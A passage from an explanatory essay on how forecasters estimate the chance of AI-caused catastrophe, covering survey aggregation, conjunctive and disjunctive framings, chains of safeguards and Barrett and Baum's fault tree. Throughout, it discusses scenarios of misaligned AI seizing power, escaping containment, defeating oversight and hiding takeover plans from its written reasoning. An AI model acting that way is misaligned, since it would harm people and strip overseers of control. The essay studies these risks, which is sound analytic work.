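| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total given directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

By these averages, the respondents were slightly more worried than the fund. The 1.6% comes from a different calculation, which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has found signs of alien life. The author picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. The author repeated this to produce 5,000 artificial forecasts.

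About half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. The author concluded that humanity more likely than not lives in a low-risk world, where the chance of this kind of catastrophe is under 3%. The forecasts cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the product small, and later answers can't raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

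The result depended heavily on the most extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the headline figure to about 7%.

### The objection to independent sampling

Another commenter objected that the method mixes different people's answers in a single forecast. If Aida gives 10% for each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, with an average of 47%. If the answer for each step is instead drawn at random from one of them, the average falls to 2.6%, and a typical forecast, with three answers from each, is about 0.1%. But Aida and Bjorn probably disagree because they have different pictures of the world, and most of the mixed forecasts combine answers in a way that neither of them believes. If Bjorn is wrong about the first step, that is also a reason to trust him less about the second.

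The author called this "unquestionably the strongest argument" against using the method for AI risk. The essay had already warned that the method breaks down when steps are correlated, and gave an example in which the correlation would lower the risk. If the first AGI is a simulated human brain, it may be easy to align because it already has human values.

In reply, the author published the correlations between respondents' answers. These correlations were stronger than chance would produce, but they mostly involved the alignment question, and the author didn't think they were large enough to change the conclusion. Merging some of the steps had also barely changed the headline figure.

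A third commenter proposed a better test, which was to multiply each respondent's own answers and compare the results with the artificial forecasts:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial forecasts | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Respondents' own products | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the two rows would differ a little even without correlation. The author accepted that independent sampling might roughly halve the results, but thought this tolerable when people were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

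The table also shows that the headline figure is low mainly because it uses the geometric mean of odds. Switching to that from the ordinary mean cuts the answer by a factor of six or seven, whereas the sampling cuts the ordinary mean by a factor of less than two. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds (25% becomes 1 to 3, or 0.33), multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root (where n is the number of forecasts), and converts the result back to a probability. A few forecasts very close to zero can lower this average a lot.

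### Which average to bet on

The geometric mean of odds is the wrong way to combine an event's probabilities in different possible worlds, though it can be a good way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. In one commenter's example, a player wins a game only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and a player who doesn't know which it is should bet as though it were 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which would lead the player to turn down good bets. In the example of hard and easy worlds, it would give 0.1% instead of the correct 27%.

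The author's conclusion requires that the 5,000 forecasts describe possible worlds. If they do, the probability of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, 9.65%. Without the scrambling, that mean is 17.3%, slightly above the fund's 15%.

The author only weakly preferred the geometric mean and said that the spread of risks mattered more than any average. In one reply, the author compared the problem to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician once worked. The yearly chance of a fire might average 10%, but be 50% in the houses he wired and 1% in the others. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before spending money on fire precautions. By the same reasoning, funders should try to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low. The author thought the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

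This is sensible advice if there are two such kinds of world, but the survey can't show that there are. A commenter imagined two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. One thinks something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide it, and the other thinks alignment is either so easy that humanity will almost certainly survive or so hard that it almost certainly won't. Only the second person believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds, but both would give the same answer. The spread of the 5,000 forecasts measures how much the respondents disagreed, not how much each thought the risk depended on some hidden fact. To find that out, researchers would have to ask each respondent for two sets of figures, one assuming alignment is easy and the other assuming it is hard.

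## One required sequence or many routes

Saying that catastrophe requires A, B and C is equivalent, by De Morgan's law, to saying that the absence of any one of them is enough for safety. A forecaster can therefore frame catastrophe conjunctively, as requiring several things, or safety disjunctively, as requiring only one of several.

Multiplying the steps to catastrophe and adding up the routes to safety give the same answer if both use the same steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers build dangerous agents, a 50% chance that the agents are misaligned if they do, and a 50% chance that people then fail to contain them. The probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%. There are three routes to safety: nobody builds the agents (20%), they turn out aligned (40%), or they are misaligned but people contain them (20%). These add up to 80%, which again leaves 20% for catastrophe.

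A forecaster can also treat safety as the outcome that needs everything to go right. Over five decades, for example, humanity has to get through every one. If the overall chance of doing so is 80% and the risk is equal in each decade, the chance of getting through each decade, given survival so far, is about 95.6% (0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80).

The two framings give conflicting estimates when the forecaster fills in each list separately with figures that feel reasonable. Giving each of the three steps toward catastrophe a 50% probability produces a risk of 12.5%. Giving humanity a 90% chance of surviving each of five decades produces a risk of 41%. Logic alone can't establish which list to trust.

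*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post on LessWrong, uses a shopping trip to show that the same event can sound more or less likely depending on how it is described. Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty or needs a coffee machine, so a purchase sounds likely. It sounds less likely when described as requiring money, a reason to buy something and an open shop. The post quotes a 2011 remark by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that one can rephrase any prediction so that it seems to require indefinitely many conditions.

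Most real disasters mix the two forms. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and one by Nate Soares as disjunctive, but calls both simplifications.

### Soares's chain for survival

Soares thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a chain of events. His figures for Carlsmith's three-premise argument (85%, 95% and 95%) multiply to 77%, which he thought was too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he also gave quick estimates for the six-premise version (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%). These multiply to 69%, which he took as a sign that longer chains were lowering even his own answers.

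He worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the form of the argument. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which produces 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. The 5% lies between these totals, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. This is weak evidence for the worry, since Carlsmith argues separately for each of his six figures, which range from 40% to 95%.

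Carlsmith had tried to correct for framing by rewriting his premises as ways to avoid catastrophe. Soares replied that this doesn't help, because any one of them is still enough for survival. A 50% chance of escape at each of six steps gives humanity a 98% chance of surviving. He proposed separately listing what survival requires, then reconciling that list with the one for catastrophe.

For example, survival might require that people have at least 20 years to prepare, that alignment is fairly easy, and that researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own figures. They illustrate how unremarkable estimates for each condition can imply a 77.5% risk of catastrophe.

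Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. People might align an easy system in ten years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if all three conditions hold, which has a 22.5% chance, and has a 50% chance of surviving otherwise. The overall chance of survival is then 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or about 61%. Treating a helpful condition as a requirement can therefore make a chain for survival much too pessimistic and a chain for catastrophe much too optimistic.

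Both men accepted that some outcomes are conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for them to occur. Carlsmith's example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The two disagreed about whether surviving advanced AI is at all conjunctive.

In 2022 Soares published a fuller list of what has to go right, in three groups. First, there must be a way to use AI that prevents other AI from destroying the world, and a leading developer must know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out without governments getting in the way. Second, researchers must solve alignment well enough, which means spotting every lethal problem early and doing much of the work before they have an advanced system to study. Third, the developer's managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology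 or split into rival groups.

Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, but he didn't get this by multiplying the probabilities of the items. He conceded that some items can make up for others, and that they are correlated because a more competent civilisation would do better at all of them. The chance of survival is at least the chance that humanity is more competent than he thinks and that this extra competence would be enough.

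An invented example shows how much this concession could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of the three groups independently has an 80% chance of going well, and if it isn't, each independently has a 10% chance. Each group then has a 17% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances together gives a 0.5% chance of survival. The correct figure is 5.2%, almost all of it from the case where humanity is competent. Soares could accept this correction and keep his 90%, but his argument would then depend much more on his low opinion of human institutions than on the length of his list.

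One commenter pointed out that the list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another mentioned that progress might be slower, or that a serious scare might lead to a huge effort to prevent disaster. Humanity could therefore survive without completing Soares's list, so multiplying the probabilities of his steps can underestimate the chance of survival, just as multiplying Carlsmith's can underestimate the chance of catastrophe by leaving out other routes to it.

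### Reaching safety and keeping it

Eli Lifland, who put the combined probability of Carlsmith's six premises at 30%, objected to asking only whether a catastrophe happens by 2070. He thinks forecasters should also ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely and stays that way. He compares this to a board game, in which players often aim for a position that makes winning nearly certain. A temporary version of such a state might be one in which the main developers agree to slow down and simpler AI programs monitor for dangerous ones while alignment research continues.

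Carlsmith's premises are that dangerous systems appear and then gain power. The steps in an estimate of lasting safety might instead be that the leading developers can make safe systems, that everybody else who could build a dangerous one refrains, and that this arrangement lasts.

Lifland thought the second of these was easy to miss in Carlsmith's framing. Readers tend to picture a particular AI system and ask whether it would take over, but safety requires that nobody deploys a system that would. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With forty developers it is 87%, so an estimate that sounds overconfident for one developer may be right for the whole group.

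A deadline also leaves some futures undecided. Suppose that out of 1,000 futures, 100 end in catastrophe by 2070, 300 reach lasting safety by then, and 600 do neither. The risk by 2070 is 10%, but the chance of having reached safety is only 30%. The long-run risk also depends on the undecided futures. It would be 70% if all of them ended in catastrophe, but many may turn out well. If a quarter of them end in catastrophe, the long-run risk is 25%.

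Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes would cover too much, including misuse of aligned AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. He agreed that his report could have stressed the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. Lifland used Carlsmith's premises to reach his 30% estimate, so it doesn't show how much the other framing would have changed it.

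Another forum commenter turned the idea into an exercise in which you ask whether each reassuring scenario about AI is safe in the long run and, if it isn't, list the obstacles. This commenter put the risk at about 80%. A critic distrusted the resulting list because most of the obstacles depend on the same few basic facts, such as how fast AI improves.

### When a list of routes misleads

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has described a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster lists many routes to an outcome, gives each a slightly inflated probability, and combines them until the outcome looks likely. Five independent routes at 20% each give a 67% chance that at least one occurs. If the right figure for each route is 10%, the total should be 41%, and if it is 5%, 23%.

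The contributor had rarely seen anyone do this calculation explicitly. More often, people say that the case for an outcome "is disjunctive" and leave the reader to imagine a high total, which makes the mistake harder to catch than an error in one of Carlsmith's six figures. Length alone doesn't make a list of routes wrong, though. As with a long chain, a critic has to name a figure that is too high or a route that doesn't belong.

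Overlap between routes is the easiest fault to find. Suppose a list gives 20% to "AI helps to cause a catastrophic pandemic" and 20% to "terrorists use AI to cause a catastrophe". If terrorists use AI to cause a catastrophic pandemic in 15 of every 100 futures, those 15 count toward both routes. The chance that at least one route happens is then 25%, but treating the routes as independent gives 36%, and adding their probabilities gives 40%.

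Routes that look separate may also share a requirement. Suppose all five routes at 20% need an AI system that can outwit human defenders, and there is only a 30% chance of anyone building one. The total can't exceed 30%, however many routes the forecaster lists. If such a system exists, each route has a two-in-three chance. If the routes are independent from that point on, the total is 29.9%, compared with 67% if they are treated as fully independent.

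*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* objects that the supposedly separate routes in the case for AI risk all assume that AI can rapidly improve itself. Commenters answered that the post had shown only that hidden requirements might exist. One of them listed four requirements and gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98%. Three requirements at 98% each would still allow a total probability of up to 94%, so a shared requirement substantially lowers the estimate only if there is real doubt about it.

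There is also a case for listing routes, because people tend to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. The post quotes a draft paper that cites Tversky and Kahneman for this finding. A forecaster could make both this mistake and the reverse fallacy, overestimating the probability of each route but underestimating their combined probability. The two errors might cancel out, but not necessarily.

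### Which outcome is the default

Neither kind of list covers every possible future, so the estimate depends on what the forecaster assumes about the futures left out. According to Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, debates about AI usually start by assuming that humanity survives and then look for ways it might not. A forecaster can equally start by assuming that powerful AI destroys humanity and then look for ways it might be stopped, as estimates built from "survival stories" do.

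Suppose two forecasters can describe half of all possible futures in enough detail to judge them. Within that half, they agree on which futures are catastrophes (10% of all futures) and which are safe (40%). The first forecaster treats survival as the default, so they count the other half as safe and estimate the risk at 10%. The second treats catastrophe as the default, so they count the other half as catastrophic and estimate the risk at 60%.

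Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that neither side is entitled to assume its default outcome. Any list of routes will miss some, so listing ways to reach catastrophe gives a lower bound on the risk, and listing ways to survive gives an upper bound. He recommends making both lists. In the example, they put the risk somewhere between 10% and 60%. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

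The range is only as good as the figures it is based on, and it is often too wide to be of much use. Dung warns against trying to solve this by adding a category called "everything else" and giving it a probability, because nobody can judge the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it.

The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists ways in which advanced AI might turn out very badly. The last is a "hot mess", in which many causes combine and no single event is to blame. The author guesses that this is the most likely way for things to go badly. If that is right, an estimate built around one clear sequence of events could miss most of the danger, though we can't calculate how much from a guess.

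A default can express a belief about what happens if nobody does anything special, not just a choice of presentation. Someone who expects ordinary training to produce power-seeking AI has a reason to treat the undescribed futures as dangerous, while someone who expects developers to find and fix such faults along the way has a reason to treat most of them as safe. Either belief needs an argument, and the evidence about alignment is directly relevant.

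### What added routes do to the total

Forecasters can avoid double counting by drawing a tree in which every future appears exactly once. Growiec and Prettner do this, including the good outcomes as well as the two routes to doom described earlier. The table below shows the tree's five branches when every probability in their formula is 50%. The third column adds two routes that the formula leaves out, with invented probabilities.

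| Branch | Probability | Added catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 50% | 2% (gradual loss of control) |
| Transformative AI, but no AI takeover | 25% | 2.5% (human misuse) |
| Takeover by AI that is aligned and can correct its goals | 6.25% | none |
| Takeover by AI that is misaligned from the start | 12.5% | already counted |
| Takeover by aligned AI that can't correct its goals | 6.25% | already counted |

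The original risk is the sum of the last two branches, 18.75%. Misuse adds 2.5 percentage points if people use AI to cause an existential catastrophe in 10% of the futures where AI doesn't take over. Gradual loss of control adds 2 points if it happens in 4% of the futures without transformative AI. The total rises to 23.25% because the forecaster now believes two more things can go wrong. A forecaster who gave both routes a probability of zero would still get 18.75% from the enlarged tree.

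These routes need their own steps. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system that works as its designers intended, so that route does not include Carlsmith's premise about alignment. Gradual loss of control would become an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lost any realistic way to take back the decisions they had handed over.

Growiec and Prettner's takeover step covers AI that comes to make society's main decisions, including cases where people hand those decisions over slowly. Counting those cases again as a separate route would inflate the total, so the table includes gradual loss only in futures where AI never becomes that capable.

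Vredenburgh gives a reason to include those futures. She draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war that somebody starts, and accumulative ones, which build up as connected systems grow fragile. Vredenburgh models the second kind on a financial crisis. No single bank causes it, and banks that run down their cash reserves can look sound until a shock arrives. Widespread use of AI might weaken institutions in a similar way, so limiting AI's capabilities would not remove the danger. People might also get no warning from small accidents, since the system absorbs them until it is close to breaking.

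Adding routes to the list can also broaden what counts as a catastrophe. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* includes a shift of world power toward authoritarian countries, which would be very bad for many people but might not be permanent. Vredenburgh would count a future in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing as an existential threat. A forecaster who adds such cases will get a higher probability partly because the estimate covers more outcomes.

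Reducing the risk from one route can also increase the risk from another. According to the essay, restricting access to powerful AI may prevent misuse but help a small group concentrate power. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and concentrated power has an independent 5% chance, for a total of 14.5%. If restrictions cut the first to 4% but raise the second to 10%, the total is 13.6%. In a chain that covered only misuse, the risk would appear to fall by more than half.

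## Estimates built from safeguards that must all fail

In some chains, each step is not a development but the failure of a safeguard that could have saved humanity, such as a ban on dangerous AI or a method for making it safe. Catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. People who study accidents call this the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

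The forecaster multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If four safeguards each work half the time, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each works one time in ten, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Splitting a development into smaller steps should leave the estimated probability of disaster unchanged, but adding a real safeguard should lower it. A forecaster who counts the same safeguard twice under different names will therefore get an estimate that is too low, and one who overlooks a safeguard will get an estimate that is too high.

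### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false. They describe two ways for each premise to fail and call the four possibilities survival stories. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. An AI takeover of government that left people free in their private lives wouldn't count as destruction.

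The first story is a technical plateau, in which the science is too hard for anyone ever to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Perhaps bigger language models will never learn to plan, or developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for decades but probably not for the thousands of years they consider. Even without superintelligence, millions of systems about as clever as people could be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons.

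In the second story, a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Governments don't agree that the danger is real, AI is profitable, and a country that stops will see its rivals carry on. A serious accident might change minds, but the biggest accidents, which are the most likely to lead to a ban, are also the least likely to happen. Nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors, but people still drive cars even though crashes kill over a million people a year.

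In the third story, alignment, powerful systems exist but have no reason to destroy humanity. These include indifferent systems, such as one interested only in pure mathematics. But companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, so developers will build systems that act against some people's interests. Even indifferent systems would compete with people for energy and materials. If a system left Earth without doing harm, its developers would try to build a more useful one.

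In the last story, oversight, some powerful systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Every way of doing this relies on something fallible, such as a human inspector or a shutdown switch, and small yearly risks add up over time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year (an invented figure), its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 37%. A 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years would require a yearly risk below about one in 28,000.

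The long period makes every story harder to believe. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. Their totals therefore aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, which only cover the period up to 2070.

### What the four figures imply

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several imaginary forecasters. Each figure below is the chance that a protection works if the ones to its left have failed.

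| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

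They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so, because the difficulties with each story make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. They also consider a more moderate forecaster, who gives an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, this forecaster must believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau does, which they consider quite a strong view.

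The argument is weaker than it sounds, because if alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working, there is already a 75% chance that at least one works. A forecaster who gives each of the four protections a 53% chance of working gets a 5% risk of catastrophe, and one who gives each a 68% chance gets 1%. The calculation is a good argument against an estimate of 0.01% but a much weaker one against 1% or 2%, unless the difficulties are serious enough to rule out 68% as well.

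There may be more than these four stories. For example, several misaligned systems might restrain one another, though Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an unusual form of oversight. A fifth protection with a 20% chance of working after the others failed would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%.

### Five protections against misaligned AI

The 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog, whose real name is Matthew Adelstein, has the same form. His review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, presents the five stages as things that could prevent disaster:

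| Protection | Chance that it works, given that the earlier ones fail | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned AI | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Most of the reduction comes from the two alignment steps. Adelstein thinks that if developers reward a system for good behaviour in enough situations, it will probably turn out well, much as a rat learns from food and shocks. He adds that the models' written reasoning hasn't shown them planning to take over, and that they aren't yet clever enough to hide such plans. If ordinary training fails, he expects researchers to test systems in staged situations, build lie detectors for them, and get help from weaker AI.

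He expects near misses because an AI would probably go through a period when it wanted power but couldn't yet seize it. He points out that people shut down nuclear plants after Chernobyl even though the risks were low. The last protection is that the AI might need experiments it couldn't run in secret, or that there might be no cheap technology that kills everyone. He originally gave this protection a 30% chance of saving humanity, which implies a total risk of 2.3%. He lowered it to 20% after learning that people may soon be able to run advanced AI on a personal computer.

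The 2.6% is only the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Adelstein estimates about an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI, which these five protections weren't meant to prevent.

### Counting one protection twice

Adelstein's own reasons are the best evidence for Harms's complaint that the conditions hadn't really shaped Adelstein's numbers. Adelstein supports the second 70% by saying that developers can direct a system's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest) and can train it in many environments. But ordinary training, which has already failed by this stage, consists largely of these methods.

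Harms suggested merging the two protections into one with a 91% chance of working. This wouldn't change the total, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but it makes the claim easier to judge. Someone who finds 70% reasonable for each protection may hesitate to give 91% to the combined claim that researchers will solve alignment in time, by one method or another, and that everyone who builds a dangerous system will use the solution. If they say 75% instead, the total rises to 7.2%.

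Harms had to correct part of his reply. Adelstein had called ordinary training "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and Harms criticised that specific technique. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong copy of the reply, thought Adelstein meant current methods in general, and Harms agreed that he should have checked. The correction weakens his criticism of the first 70% but strengthens the charge of double counting, because if ordinary training includes everything developers already do, fewer methods are left for the next step.

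Harms also thought a 60% chance was far too high for the shutdown. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the shutdown has only a 33% chance of working, and Adelstein's total rises to 4.4%. Harms distrusts this kind of multiplication, and his own five conditions are linked too, since an AI that had killed thousands of people would be easy to notice and easier to unite against. Humanity needs only one of the five protections to work, as a commenter pointed out, but a single protection may still need several things to go right.

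The last step has a similar problem. An AI that needs visible experiments is at a disadvantage only if somebody would stop it, and Adelstein's 20% applies to futures in which nobody has stopped it. Harms would replace the five stages with two, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. On Adelstein's figures, once people have built it, the risk is only 2.9%. Harms thinks anyone who puts that risk below 5% is either overconfident or uninformed.

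Adelstein answered some of these points in correspondence with Harms. He said he used "not building superintelligence" to mean not building it until the very distant future. He thought the smallest incident that might lead to a shutdown was an AI's first murder or its involvement in a long-running criminal enterprise. He also agreed that existing models had seemed harmless more because they weren't very agentic than because they were nice. This affects the first 70%, since good behaviour from systems that seldom act on their own is weaker evidence about systems that often do.

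### Protections that fail together

Adelstein's two alignment steps share a common cause, the difficulty of alignment. Even a fairly weak common cause can matter a great deal.

Suppose humanity has four protections, each of which fails 30% of the time. If they are independent, all four fail 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that a quarter of possible worlds are hard, and that each protection fails 60% of the time in those worlds and 20% of the time in the others. Each still fails 30% of the time on average. But all four fail in 13% of the hard worlds and 0.16% of the others. The overall rate is 3.4%, four times the rate if they were independent. The correlation between any two protections is only 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together.

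| Protection | Chance that it fails, given that the earlier ones failed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 40% | 12% |
| Third | 50% | 6% |
| Fourth | 56% | 3.4% |

Each change in the middle column looks small, and a forecaster could easily write 30% four times without noticing the error. Adelstein gives 30% for the failure of ordinary training and 30% again for the failure of better methods. One way to check the second figure is to ask what he would have said about better methods *before* learning that ordinary training had failed. If he would have said 15% or 20%, his 30% already allows for the link between the two failures, but if he would still have said 30%, the first failure has not affected his estimate.

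Cappelen and colleagues describe the difficulties facing their four stories as structurally independent, but later accept that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to control, and both protections depend on fallible people and tools. If the moderate optimist lowered the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed from 50% to 25%, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 9.4%. Competition between developers could also defeat several protections, since it makes a ban harder to agree on and developers less willing to adopt safety methods that slow them down.

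One safeguard can also make another less likely to work. In a scenario from *AI Survival Stories*, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt the research, and in 2040 developers release a stronger system that gets past the measure and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban. The paper says that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents to get one, though it doesn't conclude that they should let accidents happen.

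In a hypothetical example, a ban has a 30% chance of working, and oversight has a 40% chance of working if there is no ban. The chance that both fail is 42%. Now suppose better oversight has a 60% chance of working but prevents so many accidents that the chance of a ban falls to 10%. The chance that both fail is then 36%. It would have been 28% if the chance of a ban had stayed at 30%, so the improvement still helps, but less than half as much.

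### Why the total may still be low

A low estimate could still be right despite these objections. Some protections have little to do with one another. A ban could work even if nobody ever learned how to align AI, and whether a cheap weapon could kill everyone depends partly on physics and biology, however well governments cooperate. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report thought alignment would probably be hard but still gave a low overall estimate, because they expected people to recover from the damage.

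However closely the protections are linked, the chance that they all fail can't exceed the chance that the most reliable one fails. In the example with four protections, the risk can't exceed 30%. Someone who accepts Adelstein's 90% chance that people build superintelligence and his 70% chance that ordinary training is enough can't put the risk above 27%, even if every later protection is certain to fail.

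High estimates also require confidence that each protection will fail. Adelstein points out that if five protections each have a 90% chance of failing, the total risk is only 59%. Reaching 95% requires about a 99% chance of failure for each. A commenter on his review objected that errors in the five figures would be correlated. Multiplying the figures is still correct if each one assumes that the earlier protections have failed, but someone who is too hopeful about one protection is probably too hopeful about the others, so the true total could be much higher than 59%.

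A pessimist might also believe in a single cause that defeats every protection, such as AI so far beyond human abilities that nothing people try will work. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how likely that cause is. If the cause has an 80% probability, and each of the five protections would otherwise have an independent 50% chance of working, the total risk is about 81%. For a total of 95%, the pessimist would have to give the cause a probability of about 95%.

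## Fault trees and event trees drawn for AI

A tree can include several routes to catastrophe, combined with the same OR and AND gates as a reactor's fault tree. This makes it easy to see where evidence or a safety measure would change the total probability.

Suppose a catastrophe requires that developers build dangerous AI and then fail to contain it. They might build either of two kinds, with independent probabilities of 30% and 10%, so the chance that they build at least one is 37%. If containment fails half the time, the risk is 18.5%. A law that halved the chance of building the first kind would cut the risk to about 12%. Halving the chance that containment fails would cut it to about 9%, because containment protects against both kinds.

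### Barrett and Baum's tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree whose top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by AI far more intelligent than people in all respects. They considered only superintelligence that develops from a "seed AI", a system that makes a more intelligent successor, which then makes an even more intelligent one.

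An AND gate below the top event joins two conditions, that the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and that it uses this advantage to cause a catastrophe. The AI gains the advantage only if this kind of self-improvement is possible, people build a seed AI, and containment fails. It causes a catastrophe only if humans fail to give it safe goals, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe.

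The tree branches below this chain of six requirements. People could build a seed AI to a new design, by copying a human brain in software, or in some other way. Copying a brain has its own AND gate, because somebody has to scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation. The branch on safe goals is the most detailed. It covers three approaches (mathematical proof before launch, training the AI as it improves, and anything else). Each approach can fail in five ways, such as a wrong theory or a bug in the code, and each of these failures can happen before or during the AI's rapid improvement, which makes 30 basic events.

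Barrett and Baum also added five interventions, including boards that review risky research and measures that confine an AI. Arrows run from each intervention to the events it could affect. For example, a review board might easily find a large dedicated project but miss an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

Barrett and Baum made each event in the tree true or false instead of giving it a probability, because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research. The tree therefore shows which combinations of events lead to catastrophe, but not how likely each combination is.

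They labeled two gates "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which type to draw. One of these gates joins four types of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI. The protection fails only if all four measures fail (an AND gate) when any one measure is enough, but it fails if any one does (an OR gate) when the AI needs all four. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the protection fails 6% of the time with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate, so choosing the right gate matters far more here than refining the 50% estimate.

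Even when a gate looks settled, it can be unclear whether it is an AND or an OR. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but they explain in the next sentence that the AI must both become superintelligent *and* escape containment. If each failure has an independent 50% probability, containment fails with 75% probability on the first reading and 25% on the second.

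In a companion paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy used the tree to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed about whether people could evaluate an AI's values, whether they could give it good ones, and whether it would develop good ones by itself. In an initial calculation, Baum and his colleagues found that these differences could have a large effect on the estimated risk.

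Suppose, for example, that two experts agree that the other four requirements have a combined probability of 10%. One gives an 80% chance that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe and a 90% chance that the AI doesn't fix its own goals, for a total of 7.2%. The other gives 30% and 40%, for a total of 1.2%. Because they disagree only about the AI's goals, discussing brain scanning would not bring their totals closer.

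The companion paper also found that the best strength of confinement depends on the balance between the first two points of disagreement. Goertzel has argued that contact with the world could make an AI safer than confinement would in some circumstances.

### Adapting nuclear methods

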